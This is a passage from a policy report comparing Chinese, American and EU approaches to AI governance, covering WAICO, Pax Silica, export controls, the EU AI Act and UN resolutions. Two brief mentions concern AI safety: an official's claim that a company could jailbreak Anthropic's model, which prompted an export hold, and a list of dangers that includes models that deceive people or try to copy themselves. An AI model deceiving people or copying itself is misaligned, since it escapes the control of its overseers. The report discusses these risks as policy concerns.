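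The remark about Africa seems inconsistent with the Reuters count, in which African countries made up ten of the 29 founders, a larger share than at Bletchley or Paris. The speakers may have meant that few senior African politicians came. China's foreign ministry named five foreign signatories in its announcement, and none was African. The complaint about rank has more support. The five were deputy prime ministers, a minister and a Kremlin official. Of the eight countries that signed at the end of July, only Brunei and Togo sent ministers. Ambassadors signed for five of the others, and a chargé d'affaires signed for Vietnam. Ambassadors often sign treaties, so this is evidence of modest enthusiasm, not of an empty agreement.

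The speakers were also right that the agreement demands little of its members, but that is normal for a new organisation that wants many to join, and outsiders can check some of China's promises. The sceptics will have a much stronger case if, by the end of 2027, China has not trained the 5,000 people and the 30 countries have no weather-warning system.

If WAICO's main effect comes through standards, both sides may be focusing on the wrong issue. Sytnik, who wants Russia to remain a member, describes the organisation as a continuation of China's long effort to spread its technical standards. Beijing has founded technical committees, placed its experts on international ones and written Chinese requirements into contracts and aid programmes. A ministry that trains its staff on Chinese models and adopts matching standards will find it expensive to change supplier later. It would gain access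 to AI but become more dependent on China, much as buyers of the American infrastructure Vance promotes would become more dependent on the United States.

### How China treats catastrophic risk at home

Chinese policymakers are also concerned about the dangers of AI. They regulated chatbots earlier than most governments, issuing interim measures in July 2023 on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or video. Xia (2024), in *Diplomatic relationship-building in the age of generative AI*, explains that China's rules target particular algorithms and require companies to enter them in a state registry, whereas the EU's AI Act sorts uses by risk. China has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content.

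These binding rules mostly govern what AI tells people. Xia compares European fears of disinformation with Chinese fears that generative AI could undermine Party rule. Catastrophic risk has appeared mainly in guidance, especially the September 2025 framework, which warned of weapons knowledge and loss of control. But according to the Brookings participants, Chinese AI law also includes the three categories in the *International AI Safety Report* (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk), which have led officials to track such risks.

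Expert documents go further than the law. The World Internet Conference report was led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and Chinese state companies. Its chapter on safety, which comes before the chapter on equal development, discusses preventing "major global risks". The report also states that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, and it calls for a global system of safety governance centred on the United Nations. The report shows what Chinese experts can say in public with official backing, but it does not bind any ministry.

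Some of the Brookings participants thought Beijing would act on catastrophic risk only when it saw evidence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Others thought recent American actions and new frontier models had already begun to change its view. Chinese companies talk about AGI and superintelligence much as American ones do, but the government has treated AI like earlier information technologies, as something to spread through the economy quickly. A government that expects AI to resemble those technologies has less reason to prepare for loss of control, whatever its experts write.

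China has nonetheless begun to seek partners for testing. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating models. Daws thinks China could attend meetings of the international network of testing institutes, and that an independent body could watch for dangers after models are released. The dangers he lists include modified open-source models and systems that deceive people or try to copy themselves.

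That concern applies to the most valuable part of China's offer, its downloadable models. Beijing can order a company to take a chatbot off the Chinese market, but it cannot recall a model that a user in Nairobi or Jakarta has already downloaded and changed.

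## American AI exports and the Pax Silica partnership

The United States also offers other countries access to AI, but it wants them to buy from American companies and avoid Chinese technology. On 23 July 2025, three days before China published its own plan in Shanghai, the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) quotes two of the plan's aims: to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards "throughout the world", and to turn the country's lead into "an enduring global alliance". The administration expected the same exports to achieve both the first aim, which is commercial, and the second, which concerns security.

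### The export programme

On the same day, President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which created the American AI Exports Program. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), makes it American policy to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". A foreign ministry that buys American AI therefore gains a useful technology and, in the US government's view, removes a security risk.

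Under the programme, groups of companies propose packages to the Commerce Department. Each package must cover the whole "stack" of layers that an AI service needs: chips, servers and cloud services, data systems, models, cybersecurity, and applications for particular settings such as hospitals or farms. The companies name the countries they want to sell to, explain who will build, own and operate the data centres, and list the federal help they would like. Every package must comply with American export controls. According to IAPS's *Promoting the Stack*, the Action Plan also requires the deals to meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards".

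Companies whose packages the department selects can seek federal loans, loan guarantees, equity investment and insurance against political risk. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that they also get support from American diplomats and faster reviews of export licences. The government restricts these exports for security reasons, but it is offering faster reviews as a sales incentive.

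The order also directs the secretary of state to look for foreign regulations that make American products less competitive and to help partner countries write "pro-innovation" rules. Vance had complained about European regulation in Paris five months earlier, and the order made the State Department responsible for addressing such complaints.

The administration describes these efforts as a way for other countries to gain control over their technology. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, rejected global governance of AI in favour of "real AI sovereignty", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). In Europe, by contrast, "sovereignty" usually means depending less on American suppliers. A country with American equipment in its own data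 centres does control more of its technology than one that rents a service from abroad, but how much more depends on which layers of the stack it owns.

### The Pax Silica Declaration

The export programme focuses on selling a finished product, while Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in Washington on 12 December 2025, covers the supply chain behind it, from minerals and electricity to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, leads Pax Silica. The name combines the Latin word for peace with silica, the raw material of silicon chips.

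Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the launch, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026): the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as signatories, but the Dutch government joined only in June 2026. Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD attended as guests.

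The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls AI a "transformative force" for long-term prosperity and predicts that it will create demand for energy, minerals, factories and "new markets not yet invented". Its signatories also want to reduce "excessive dependencies", act against dumping and overcapacity, and protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". Western governments regularly make such complaints about China, but the declaration does not name it. The State Department's own description was a little blunter, mentioning "coercive dependencies", though the department also insisted that the partnership was "not about isolating others", as The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies* reports.

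The Declaration's central promise is that the signatories "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. They commit only to trying, and the Declaration is not legally binding. In return, they recognise the importance of cooperating to enforce their technology protection policies, which would include export controls. Partners are therefore customers who also help decide who is denied the technology. The signatories call "trustworthy systems" essential to their security and prosperity but do not say how to test whether a system is trustworthy.

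For some governments, this was much better than Washington's previous offer. The Biden administration's chip rule, which Trump withdrew, would have put India in a second tier of countries that needed licences for advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls Pax Silica a "volte-face" because it promises trusted partners the full stack and, as of March, had no licensing requirement. Carnegie also interprets the initiative as a way to contain Chinese technology, and expects Indian officials to welcome that. India has since joined.

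### The Joint Statement and what it leaves out

Ten new partners joined at the second Pax Silica summit on 25 and 26 June 2026: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. That made 24 signatories, according to Tanner and colleagues. Taiwan endorsed the principles separately.

The United States and 34 other governments signed a second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which is about 350 words long and has three priorities. The first is "pro-innovation" regulation, meant to let people "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems". The second is cooperation on energy, minerals, skills and chips, including joint exports of "our AI stack" to partner countries. The third is private investment in data centres, computing power and models, both open and closed.

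The words "risk", "safety" and "harm" do not appear in the text. "Trusted" appears six times, applied to partnership, collaboration, AI ecosystems, chip-making, connectivity and models. It mostly describes the supplier or the relationship, and a model from a trusted ally can still help a criminal write malicious software. The signatories do not mention misuse, accidents, testing before release or loss of control. They also leave out job losses and the strain that data centres put on electricity grids, which the G7 leaders had acknowledged in their "AI for Prosperity" statement a year before. Poorer countries appear only as export markets, if at all.

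The signatories could reasonably have left out safety if they had kept to minerals and chips, since an economic partnership does not need to cover it. But they addressed regulation first, and governments mostly regulate AI because they think it can do harm. Because the statement mentions no harm, the only problem left for policy to solve is that rules might slow companies down. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) fairly summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, although the signatories never mention strict rules.

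### Executive Order 14409

The American government did think AI was risky that month and had just acted on that belief twice. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, would then decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

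A developer could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Officials and the company would together choose which partners got early access, mainly to protect critical infrastructure such as hospitals, banks and utilities. The Pax Silica Declaration also uses the phrase "trusted partners", but to mean countries. The order does not specify whether an ally's hospital or bank could qualify.

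Trump kept the scheme light. He postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May because of worries about competitiveness, and the final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing. David Sacks, the chief White House adviser on AI, secured this provision because he thinks licensing would favour the largest laboratories. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order never directly mentions testing and gives NIST, which houses the American testing centre, only a consultative role.

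### The hold on Fable 5

Ten days later, on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, set out the requirement in a letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic called the decision a misunderstanding and said that the only way to be sure of complying was to cut off every customer, Americans included.

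An administration official told Axios that another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or get around the model's safety rules with cleverly written prompts. The government had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official said the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that a second official told the Financial Times that fixing the jailbreak could end the dispute. A White House spokesman described the decision as an effort to "balance" innovation and national security.

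These reasons deserve some weight. Executive Order 14409 had given federal agencies 30 days to strengthen their cyber defences, so a hold of a few weeks would have fitted that timetable. The administration had also tried persuasion first, and a voluntary system gives officials nothing else to try when a company declines. Even the European Commission, which had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models, said they raised "serious cyber security concerns" but also offered benefits for defence.

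Export law was an odd tool for the purpose, though. A jailbreak works equally well for criminals in the United States and abroad, but Lutnick's letter on its own terms would have blocked only foreign users. The hold addressed the domestic risk only because Anthropic could not easily separate its foreign users from the rest. Chinese developers were also likely to match Fable 5 within months, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, and American controls do not apply to their models.

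CEPA suspects another motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the government use its software for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Hegseth himself linked the June hold to that dispute, although The Irish Times reported that the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's most advanced models. The link gave foreign governments a reason to wonder whether their access depended on an argument between an American company and an American minister, though it does not prove that the jailbreak was a pretext.

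The R Street Institute, which had praised Vance's speech in Paris, sharply criticised the hold in *The Fable Fiasco*, objecting that the department published no criteria, gave no notice and relied on another company's claim. The institute thinks foreign customers will conclude that Washington can cut off American models at any time without explanation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that the strategy behind the export programme was "no longer relevant" to decision-makers. Applications to the programme were due by 30 June, so companies had to decide whether to bid during the dispute. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the hold might prove "a one-off" that left the programme's benefits intact.

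Kerry compares the hold with the Snowden affair, which he dealt with as acting commerce secretary. In 2013, press reports on leaked documents described an American programme that collected internet traffic from abroad. President Obama reassured Americans that the surveillance did not apply to them, and people elsewhere inferred that it did apply to them. European governments began looking for alternatives to American technology, and the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on transferring data to the United States. Kerry thinks the hold had a similar effect because it "brands allies as adversaries". He quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technological sovereignty, who called it "another wake-up call", and he counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects.

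The comparison is useful but not exact. After Snowden, customers feared that American companies would let spies see their data, and companies could partly address that fear by storing data in Europe and publishing reports on government requests. In June 2026 customers lost the product altogether, and a European data centre would not have helped. Kerry instead proposes more consultation with allies, including safety reviews through the international network of testing institutes, and a law passed by Congress. Joint reviews would at least give partner governments the evidence behind a future hold, but they would also require Washington to share details of a dangerous capability before anyone had fixed it.

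The Pax Silica summit opened 13 days after Lutnick's letter. Its Joint Statement mentions expanding access to computing power but contains no assurance that models customers rely on will remain available. At the Brookings dialogue on 23 July, participants reported that many signatories wanted that assurance. They also said that several firms were turning to Chinese models, or mixing Chinese and American ones, where American products were harder to get or too expensive.

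Selling chips is easier to reconcile with security, because a seller can ask buyers for proof of where the chips are and has less reason to refuse those who agree to provide it. The UAE, which wants large quantities of advanced American chips, has proposed a system that would let Washington verify their location, control and authorised use, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement*.

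### Doubts about the roadmap and the money

Several participants in the Brookings dialogue asked what Pax Silica offered, since it had no public framework or roadmap. They also thought its funding was small for its ambitions, although they expected more money from the CHIPS Act, the 2022 American law that subsidises chip-making. On 1 July the State Department had invited bids for three agreements worth between $1 million and $50 million each, while a single large data centre costs billions.

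The money would pay for a platform that certifies the origin of chips, minerals and AI equipment so that they clear customs faster, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, written for the think tank ORF America, Bean notes that the same tracking data could help officials enforce export controls. He mentions a $50 billion request to Congress, but that figure may be a slip, since it is a thousand times the top of the range that Tanner and colleagues give for one agreement.

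Bean supports the initiative but acknowledges objections to it. Critics call it non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and it leaves out Canada and Mexico. In its defence, he argues that AI models need chips, cables, minerals, water and electricity, and that no country, including the United States, has all of them. A loose partnership built from separate bilateral deals lets Washington ask each country for what it does best. Without the partnership, he argues, many countries would fall behind or choose less secure suppliers.

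He admits that there are "few tangible outcomes to date". He mentions a training scheme with Stanford University, the Panama pilot, a planned industrial zone in the Philippines and a proposed investment fund with SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the UAE. He wanted investment announcements, mineral contracts or groundbreaking on projects by the first anniversary in December 2026, which is a fair test that outsiders can apply.

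### Partners asked to choose

In August Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) revealed a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the Joint Statement. According to Outlook Business' *China Or US?*, officials planned to warn the signatories that they could not take part in Pax Silica while belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the officials wrote. They did not name WAICO, but its founding agreement was a month old. An American official explained the letter's purpose by saying "you can't have it both ways". The draft had no date, Reuters could not establish when the department would send it, and the department declined to comment.

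The letter would have turned an economic partnership into something closer to an alliance. Neither the Pax Silica Declaration nor the Joint Statement forbids joining other bodies, and the State Department had said at the launch that it did not want to isolate anyone. Kazakhstan, the only country known to have joined both groups, had good reason to think this was allowed. Washington had celebrated its accession in June because of its critical minerals, so expelling it would do some harm to the supply chain.

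Singapore and Indonesia would soon be in awkward positions too. Singapore helped found Pax Silica and was still considering its invitation to WAICO. Indonesia had already signed the WAICO agreement, yet Bean lists it among the countries that the port-tracking project might reach in its second phase. China's embassy in Washington said that politicising technology would "stifle global AI advances". But Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some advanced Chinese models, so a country that chose China to escape American restrictions might still face restrictions.

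On 15 November 2026, the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration, whose text appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). None of the ten partners that had joined in June signed, though they may not have been invited, since the event was a "Founders Retreat". The signatories now form an inner group that has committed to more than the other partners.

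The San Francisco signatories put security first, declaring that "economic security is fundamental to national security". They also bring back the word "risk", using it for the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technologies that AI supply chains need. They worry about theft, hostile control of ports and networks, and economic coercion, but still do not mention harm that a model causes without any enemy's involvement. They resolved to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, including one on "SI security and resilience". SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's term, and a footnote explains that for some participants it "refers to 'artificial intelligence'". The department's announcement includes none of the investments, mineral contracts or building projects that Bean had hoped to see by December.

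## The European Union as regulator, investor and partner

The European Union (EU) joined Pax Silica in June 2026 but did not sign the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. In September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, signed an international call for control of frontier AI. The EU makes law for a common market of 27 countries, steers public money into AI and negotiates with other powers. Each of these roles favours a different framing, and the EU's institutions and governments disagree about which should come first.

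### Trust as a condition of trade

The oldest European position is that trust makes trade in AI possible. In a white paper of February 2020, the Commission argued that people and companies would adopt AI only if they trusted it, and that earning that trust required laws to protect their safety and fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. By this reasoning, a strict law helps create a market. The goal fits the opportunity framing, but the proposed laws address harm, mostly to individuals rather than to states or humanity.

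The AI Act, in force since August 2024, turned this reasoning into conditions for entering the European market. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It allows "high-risk" uses, including hiring, lending and marking exams, if developers control the risks, document the system, let people oversee it and prove compliance before selling it.

The EU's AI Act also applies to foreign companies. A Californian firm that sells CV-screening software to a Dutch employer has the same duties as a Dutch firm. A contractor in Bangalore who uses AI to score loan applications for a bank in Milan also falls under the Act. The Act gives diplomats something to bargain with, because a testing body outside the EU can certify high-risk products for the European market only if its country has an agreement with the EU.

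The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the spread of EU rules beyond its borders the "Brussels effect". A company that cannot afford to lose European customers often finds it cheaper to build one product to the strictest standard than to make several versions. It then has less reason to oppose similar laws at home. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, sets duties for "high-impact" uses, much as the EU's does for "high-risk" ones, which suggests some European influence. But AI services are easier to split into versions than cars or chemicals. In 2024 Meta released an image-reading model elsewhere but kept it out of the EU, complaining of unpredictable regulation.

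The Council of Europe's convention on AI extends the concern for rights beyond the EU. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the Council of the EU, where ministers of the EU's member states meet. It opened the convention, the first binding international treaty on AI, for signature in September 2024. The Commission signed for the EU on the first day, alongside the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel and others, and Japan and Canada signed later. Governments that ratify the convention must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, assess risks in advance and give people harmed by AI a way to seek redress.

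To keep the United States in the talks, the negotiators let each government either apply the convention's duties directly to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". Governments may also exempt activities that protect national security. The convention is therefore much weaker than the AI Act, but countries that would never copy the Act can join it. It still requires more of its parties than the WAICO agreement, whose known terms oblige no member to restrict a use of AI.

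### The growth argument of 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the Commission worried that too few of the companies it regulated were European. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had warned it in September 2024 that the EU relied on foreign countries for over 80 per cent of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. Von der Leyen's promise in Paris to mobilise €200 billion was part of the Commission's response.

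In April 2025 the Commission added the AI Continent Action Plan. It planned to set up 13 "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers, and up to five gigafactories with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It also aimed to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. American companies design nearly all chips of this kind, so Europe would first have to buy very large numbers of them to build its own AI.

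Von der Leyen increasingly justified this spending in terms of security. In September 2025 she opened her annual address to the European Parliament with the words "Europe is in a fight" (von der Leyen (2025), in *2025 State of the Union Address by President von der Leyen*). She called European AI "essential for our future independence", from healthcare to defence, according to Science|Business' *Europe’s independence hinges on innovation, von der Leyen says*. She also announced a multi-billion-euro fund with private investors for start-ups in AI, quantum technology and biotechnology that would otherwise look for capital abroad.

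The International Digital Strategy, which the Commission and the EU's foreign policy chief published in June 2025, applied the growth argument to foreign policy. It proposed a "Tech Business Offer" to partner countries, combining public and private investment in areas such as AI factories, secure networks and cybersecurity. It also proposed linking the EU's existing digital partnerships, such as those with Japan and South Korea, into a network. The EU continued to promote its rules abroad, now alongside competitiveness and security. The American export programme, built on a similar idea, followed seven weeks later.

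The Commission extended the growth argument to the AI Act in November 2025, when it proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. The Commission argued that it could not reasonably enforce the duties without them. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the duties for uses such as hiring and lending to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

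The duties of companies that develop general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and lawmakers did not postpone them. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU delayed protection for job applicants and borrowers, who were central to its older argument, but kept its rules on frontier AI. Peter Kyle had set a similar priority in Britain when he removed bias from his AI institute's subjects.

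### What the EU signed in 2026

The Commission needed the agreement of the member states before it could join Pax Silica. In March 2026 it put its plan to their ambassadors in Brussels. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions with the Department of State* (2026) already described the intended result as a "non-binding instrument". Agriculture and fisheries ministers were due to endorse the talks, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission expected to receive green light from Member States*. This is normal in Brussels, where any meeting of ministers can approve a matter that ambassadors have settled.

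The ambassadors took until June to authorise the signature. Decode39's *Why Europe is joining Pax Silica* describes months of American pressure to join and doubts among several governments. Euronews (2026) reported that France and some other member states asked who would run the initiative, how it related to the G7, and whether it could limit the EU's freedom to decide on export controls and foreign investment screening. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour and wanted a united front towards Washington. After consulting the State Department, the Commission replied that the Declaration was a political statement that would not interfere with decisions inside the EU.

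According to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join US*, France also wanted member states to have a clear steering role, and the Commission gave governments guarantees about this. The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact* describes France as the loudest sceptic and reports that it called the initiative an attempt to colonise Europe. The Commission urged governments to join as a bloc, arguing that work on supply chains with like-minded partners would create openings for European firms. Finland and Sweden had already joined on their own.

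Roberto Viola, the Commission's director-general for communications and technology, signed the Pax Silica Declaration at the State Department in Washington on Tuesday 23 June, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. Some accounts date the signing to 25 June, when the Commission announced it. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that a senior official had signed on the Tuesday and said the Commission had a mandate from the member states, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). Germany and the Netherlands also signed for themselves, so they have their own seats in Pax Silica, while France takes part only through the EU.

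The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) announces that the Commission signed the Declaration "on behalf of the EU". This signature covers only the Declaration and does not amount to support for the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, a separate text from the same summit. The difference matters because the Joint Statement addresses regulation directly, whereas the Declaration does not address the AI Act.

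| Text | Date | Signature for the EU | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | September 2024 | The Commission, on behalf of the EU | Treaty; binding on parties after ratification |
| Pax Silica Declaration | June 2026 | Roberto Viola of the Commission, on behalf of the EU | Political |
| Call for control of frontier AI | September 2026 | Ursula von der Leyen, as Commission president | Political |
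| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | None on the day | Political |

Von der Leyen's signature in September was of a different kind from Viola's. On 21 September she and other leaders signed the call, each by name and office. Five days earlier, in her 2026 address to the Parliament, she had called for pacing the development of frontier models and promised closer safety cooperation with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). The version of the call published by the President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), lists leaders from only eight of the 27 member states, among them Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor. Emmanuel Macron was not on the launch list. Von der Leyen was therefore not expressing a position that all the member states had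 adopted, though Macron's absence does not show that he opposed the call, which remained open to new signatories.

### Whether the positions fit together

A government can sign both texts without contradicting itself, because the Pax Silica Declaration is mainly about supply chains and the September call is about testing and overseeing models. Australia, Singapore, Finland, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates also signed both. A state that wants safe models may need reliable chips to run its own tests.

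The leaders who signed the September call wanted stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access" to AI's benefits. Pax Silica partners promise to cooperate in protecting technology from outsiders, which in practice includes export controls and can easily widen that gap. If Washington asked the EU to help deny chips to a country that had signed the September call, the EU would have to decide which commitment to put first.

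The partners also described the June signature in opposite ways. The Commission said that international cooperation would contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty". On 3 June it had presented a Technological Sovereignty Package, with a new law to support chip-making. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that it would help to shape an alternative to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 United Nations text on digital cooperation. According to XYZ's report of the interview, he objected to the Compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty", which he thought could push states into duplicated and inefficient investments. His criticism also applied to the EU's investment in European capacity.

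This disagreement became public in November, when the United States wanted to turn Pax Silica into a broader pact on economic security. Several EU governments objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The text reprinted by Tulsa Today partly supports their objections. It includes goods, software, materials and knowledge among "sensitive technologies", a description that could cover much of a modern economy, and one of its proposed working groups deals with "pro-innovation policy frameworks".

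The EU's resistance may not have lasted. Helberg told the Financial Times that he expected the Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands to sign the Declaration the following week, according to Mesazhi's *SHBA-ja dhe 9 vende nënshkruajnë marrëveshjen për sigurinë e zinxhirëve të furnizimit*. The Declaration would still not be binding, but the working groups would give the United States regular opportunities to discuss European rules as obstacles to innovation.

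Critics also doubted whether the September call fitted the Commission's record on its own law. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, warned that a global agreement would take years and said the EU could already hold developers to account by consistently enforcing existing European law and the laws against computer attacks, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wanted prison for company heads and fines in the billions for their firms. He had a point, since von der Leyen heads the Commission, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. But when she signed, the Commission had held the power to fine the developers of these models for only seven weeks, too short a time to conclude that it would not use it.

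### Influence, simplification and dependence

Some observers think Europe is giving up its influence as a rule-maker. Corriere Comunicazioni's *Pax Silica, la mossa Ue sui chip* presents the June signature as confirmation that the European debate, which for years centred on rules, markets and rights, now centres on productive capacity. The worry has some force because the Brussels effect depends on expectations: a foreign company adapts its product only if it expects the rule to take effect and be enforced. After the Omnibus, a company selling hiring software has a reason to wait for another postponement, and a foreign ministry drafting its own law can no longer study how the European one works in practice.

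Defenders of simplification answer that a law nobody can follow reflects badly on European regulation. Companies could not have relied on unfinished standards, and authorities in 27 countries would probably have interpreted the duties differently. Draghi, who wanted the high-risk rules paused, made a related case in 2025. On this view, the delay protects European influence by allowing time to make the law workable before others judge it. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the standards being ready by December 2027, and a second postponement would make it much less credible.

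In November 2025 France and Germany called for postponing the high-risk rules by a year, slightly less than the 16 months that companies in hiring and lending eventually received. France had also opposed binding duties for general-purpose models in 2023, when Mistral AI's interests were at stake. Its scepticism about Pax Silica is therefore hard to explain as a defence of strict AI rules. France was protecting European companies' freedom to operate, from Brussels in 2023 and from Washington in the case of Pax Silica. Germany saw more to gain from partnership with the United States. Its ambassador in Washington, Jens Hanefeld, said that joining Pax Silica sent "a strong signal of cooperation".

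Others think that dependence on American technology explains the whole change. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*, a Spanish version of an article from the French investigative site Mediapart, calls the EU's position "advanced vassalage". It quotes the political scientist Benjamin Bürbaumer, who sees an American effort to secure the entire AI value chain, from raw materials to customers able to pay. In *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), Ding Chun of Fudan University warns that Europe could face American legal constraints on chips and equipment and be forced to buy more American products. The article appeared in Global Times, which has an obvious interest in discouraging Europeans from joining an American partnership, but Euronews reported that the EU is set to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips under its trade agreement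 with the United States.

Dependence explains the accession to Pax Silica better than it explains the Omnibus, which can be explained by unfinished standards and pressure from European companies. It may also help explain the September call, because European officials are asking for outside testing of models that mostly come from foreign companies. They had experienced this dependence in June, when the American hold on Anthropic's models showed how suddenly another government could cut off access.

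France also depends on American chips, but it drew a different conclusion from Germany's. On 2 December 2026 Macron's office published a call for European technological and industrial leadership and announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for research on sovereign European AI (Élysée's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026)). The Commission is trying both to join an American network and to build a European alternative. Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* accepts that the San Francisco Declaration could give Europe better information about shared risks, but notes that it guarantees Europe no share of chip production, data centres or models. Without such a share, the article argues, cooperation may only make a supply chain controlled by others safer.

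## Developing countries' priorities at New Delhi and the United Nations

Developing countries make up most of the 193 member states in the United Nations General Assembly, where each state has one vote. By contrast, Washington chooses whom to invite to Pax Silica, and only EU members vote on EU law. In 2024, the United States and China both sought the Assembly's support for their ideas about AI and presented those ideas in terms of development.

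### Two resolutions in 2024

On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, led by the United States and titled *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems for sustainable development*. The title combines the opportunity framing with the vocabulary of safety cooperation. On 1 July, the Assembly adopted a resolution led by China, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence*, whose title names what poorer countries were asking for.

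The operative paragraphs of the two resolutions, in which the Assembly states what it wants done, are more alike than their titles. Both resolutions begin with the same promise, "to bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". Both cover only civilian AI and ask for technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms", which lets the owner of a technology refuse.

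| | American-led resolution | Chinese-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Testing | Encourages testing before systems go into use | None |
| Incidents | Encourages users and outsiders to report flaws, misuse and incidents | None |
| Help for developing countries | Technology, financing, technical assistance, access to data and computing power | Training, joint laboratories, capacity-building centres, financing |
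| Trade | Little beyond "enabling" environments for innovation | A "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" |
| Sponsors on the first draft | 55 | 28 |
| Sponsors at adoption | 123 | More than 140 |

In UN resolutions, "calls upon" is stronger than "encourages". In the American-led text, the Assembly "calls upon" members to help developing countries but only "encourages" them to test AI, "where appropriate" and in line with national priorities. In the text's firmest sentence about risk, which concerns human rights, the Assembly calls on states to stop using AI systems that they cannot operate lawfully. China was also careful about cost. In its text, the Assembly only "encourages" developed countries, and developing countries able to do so, to provide more training and technology. Neither resolution names a sum of money.

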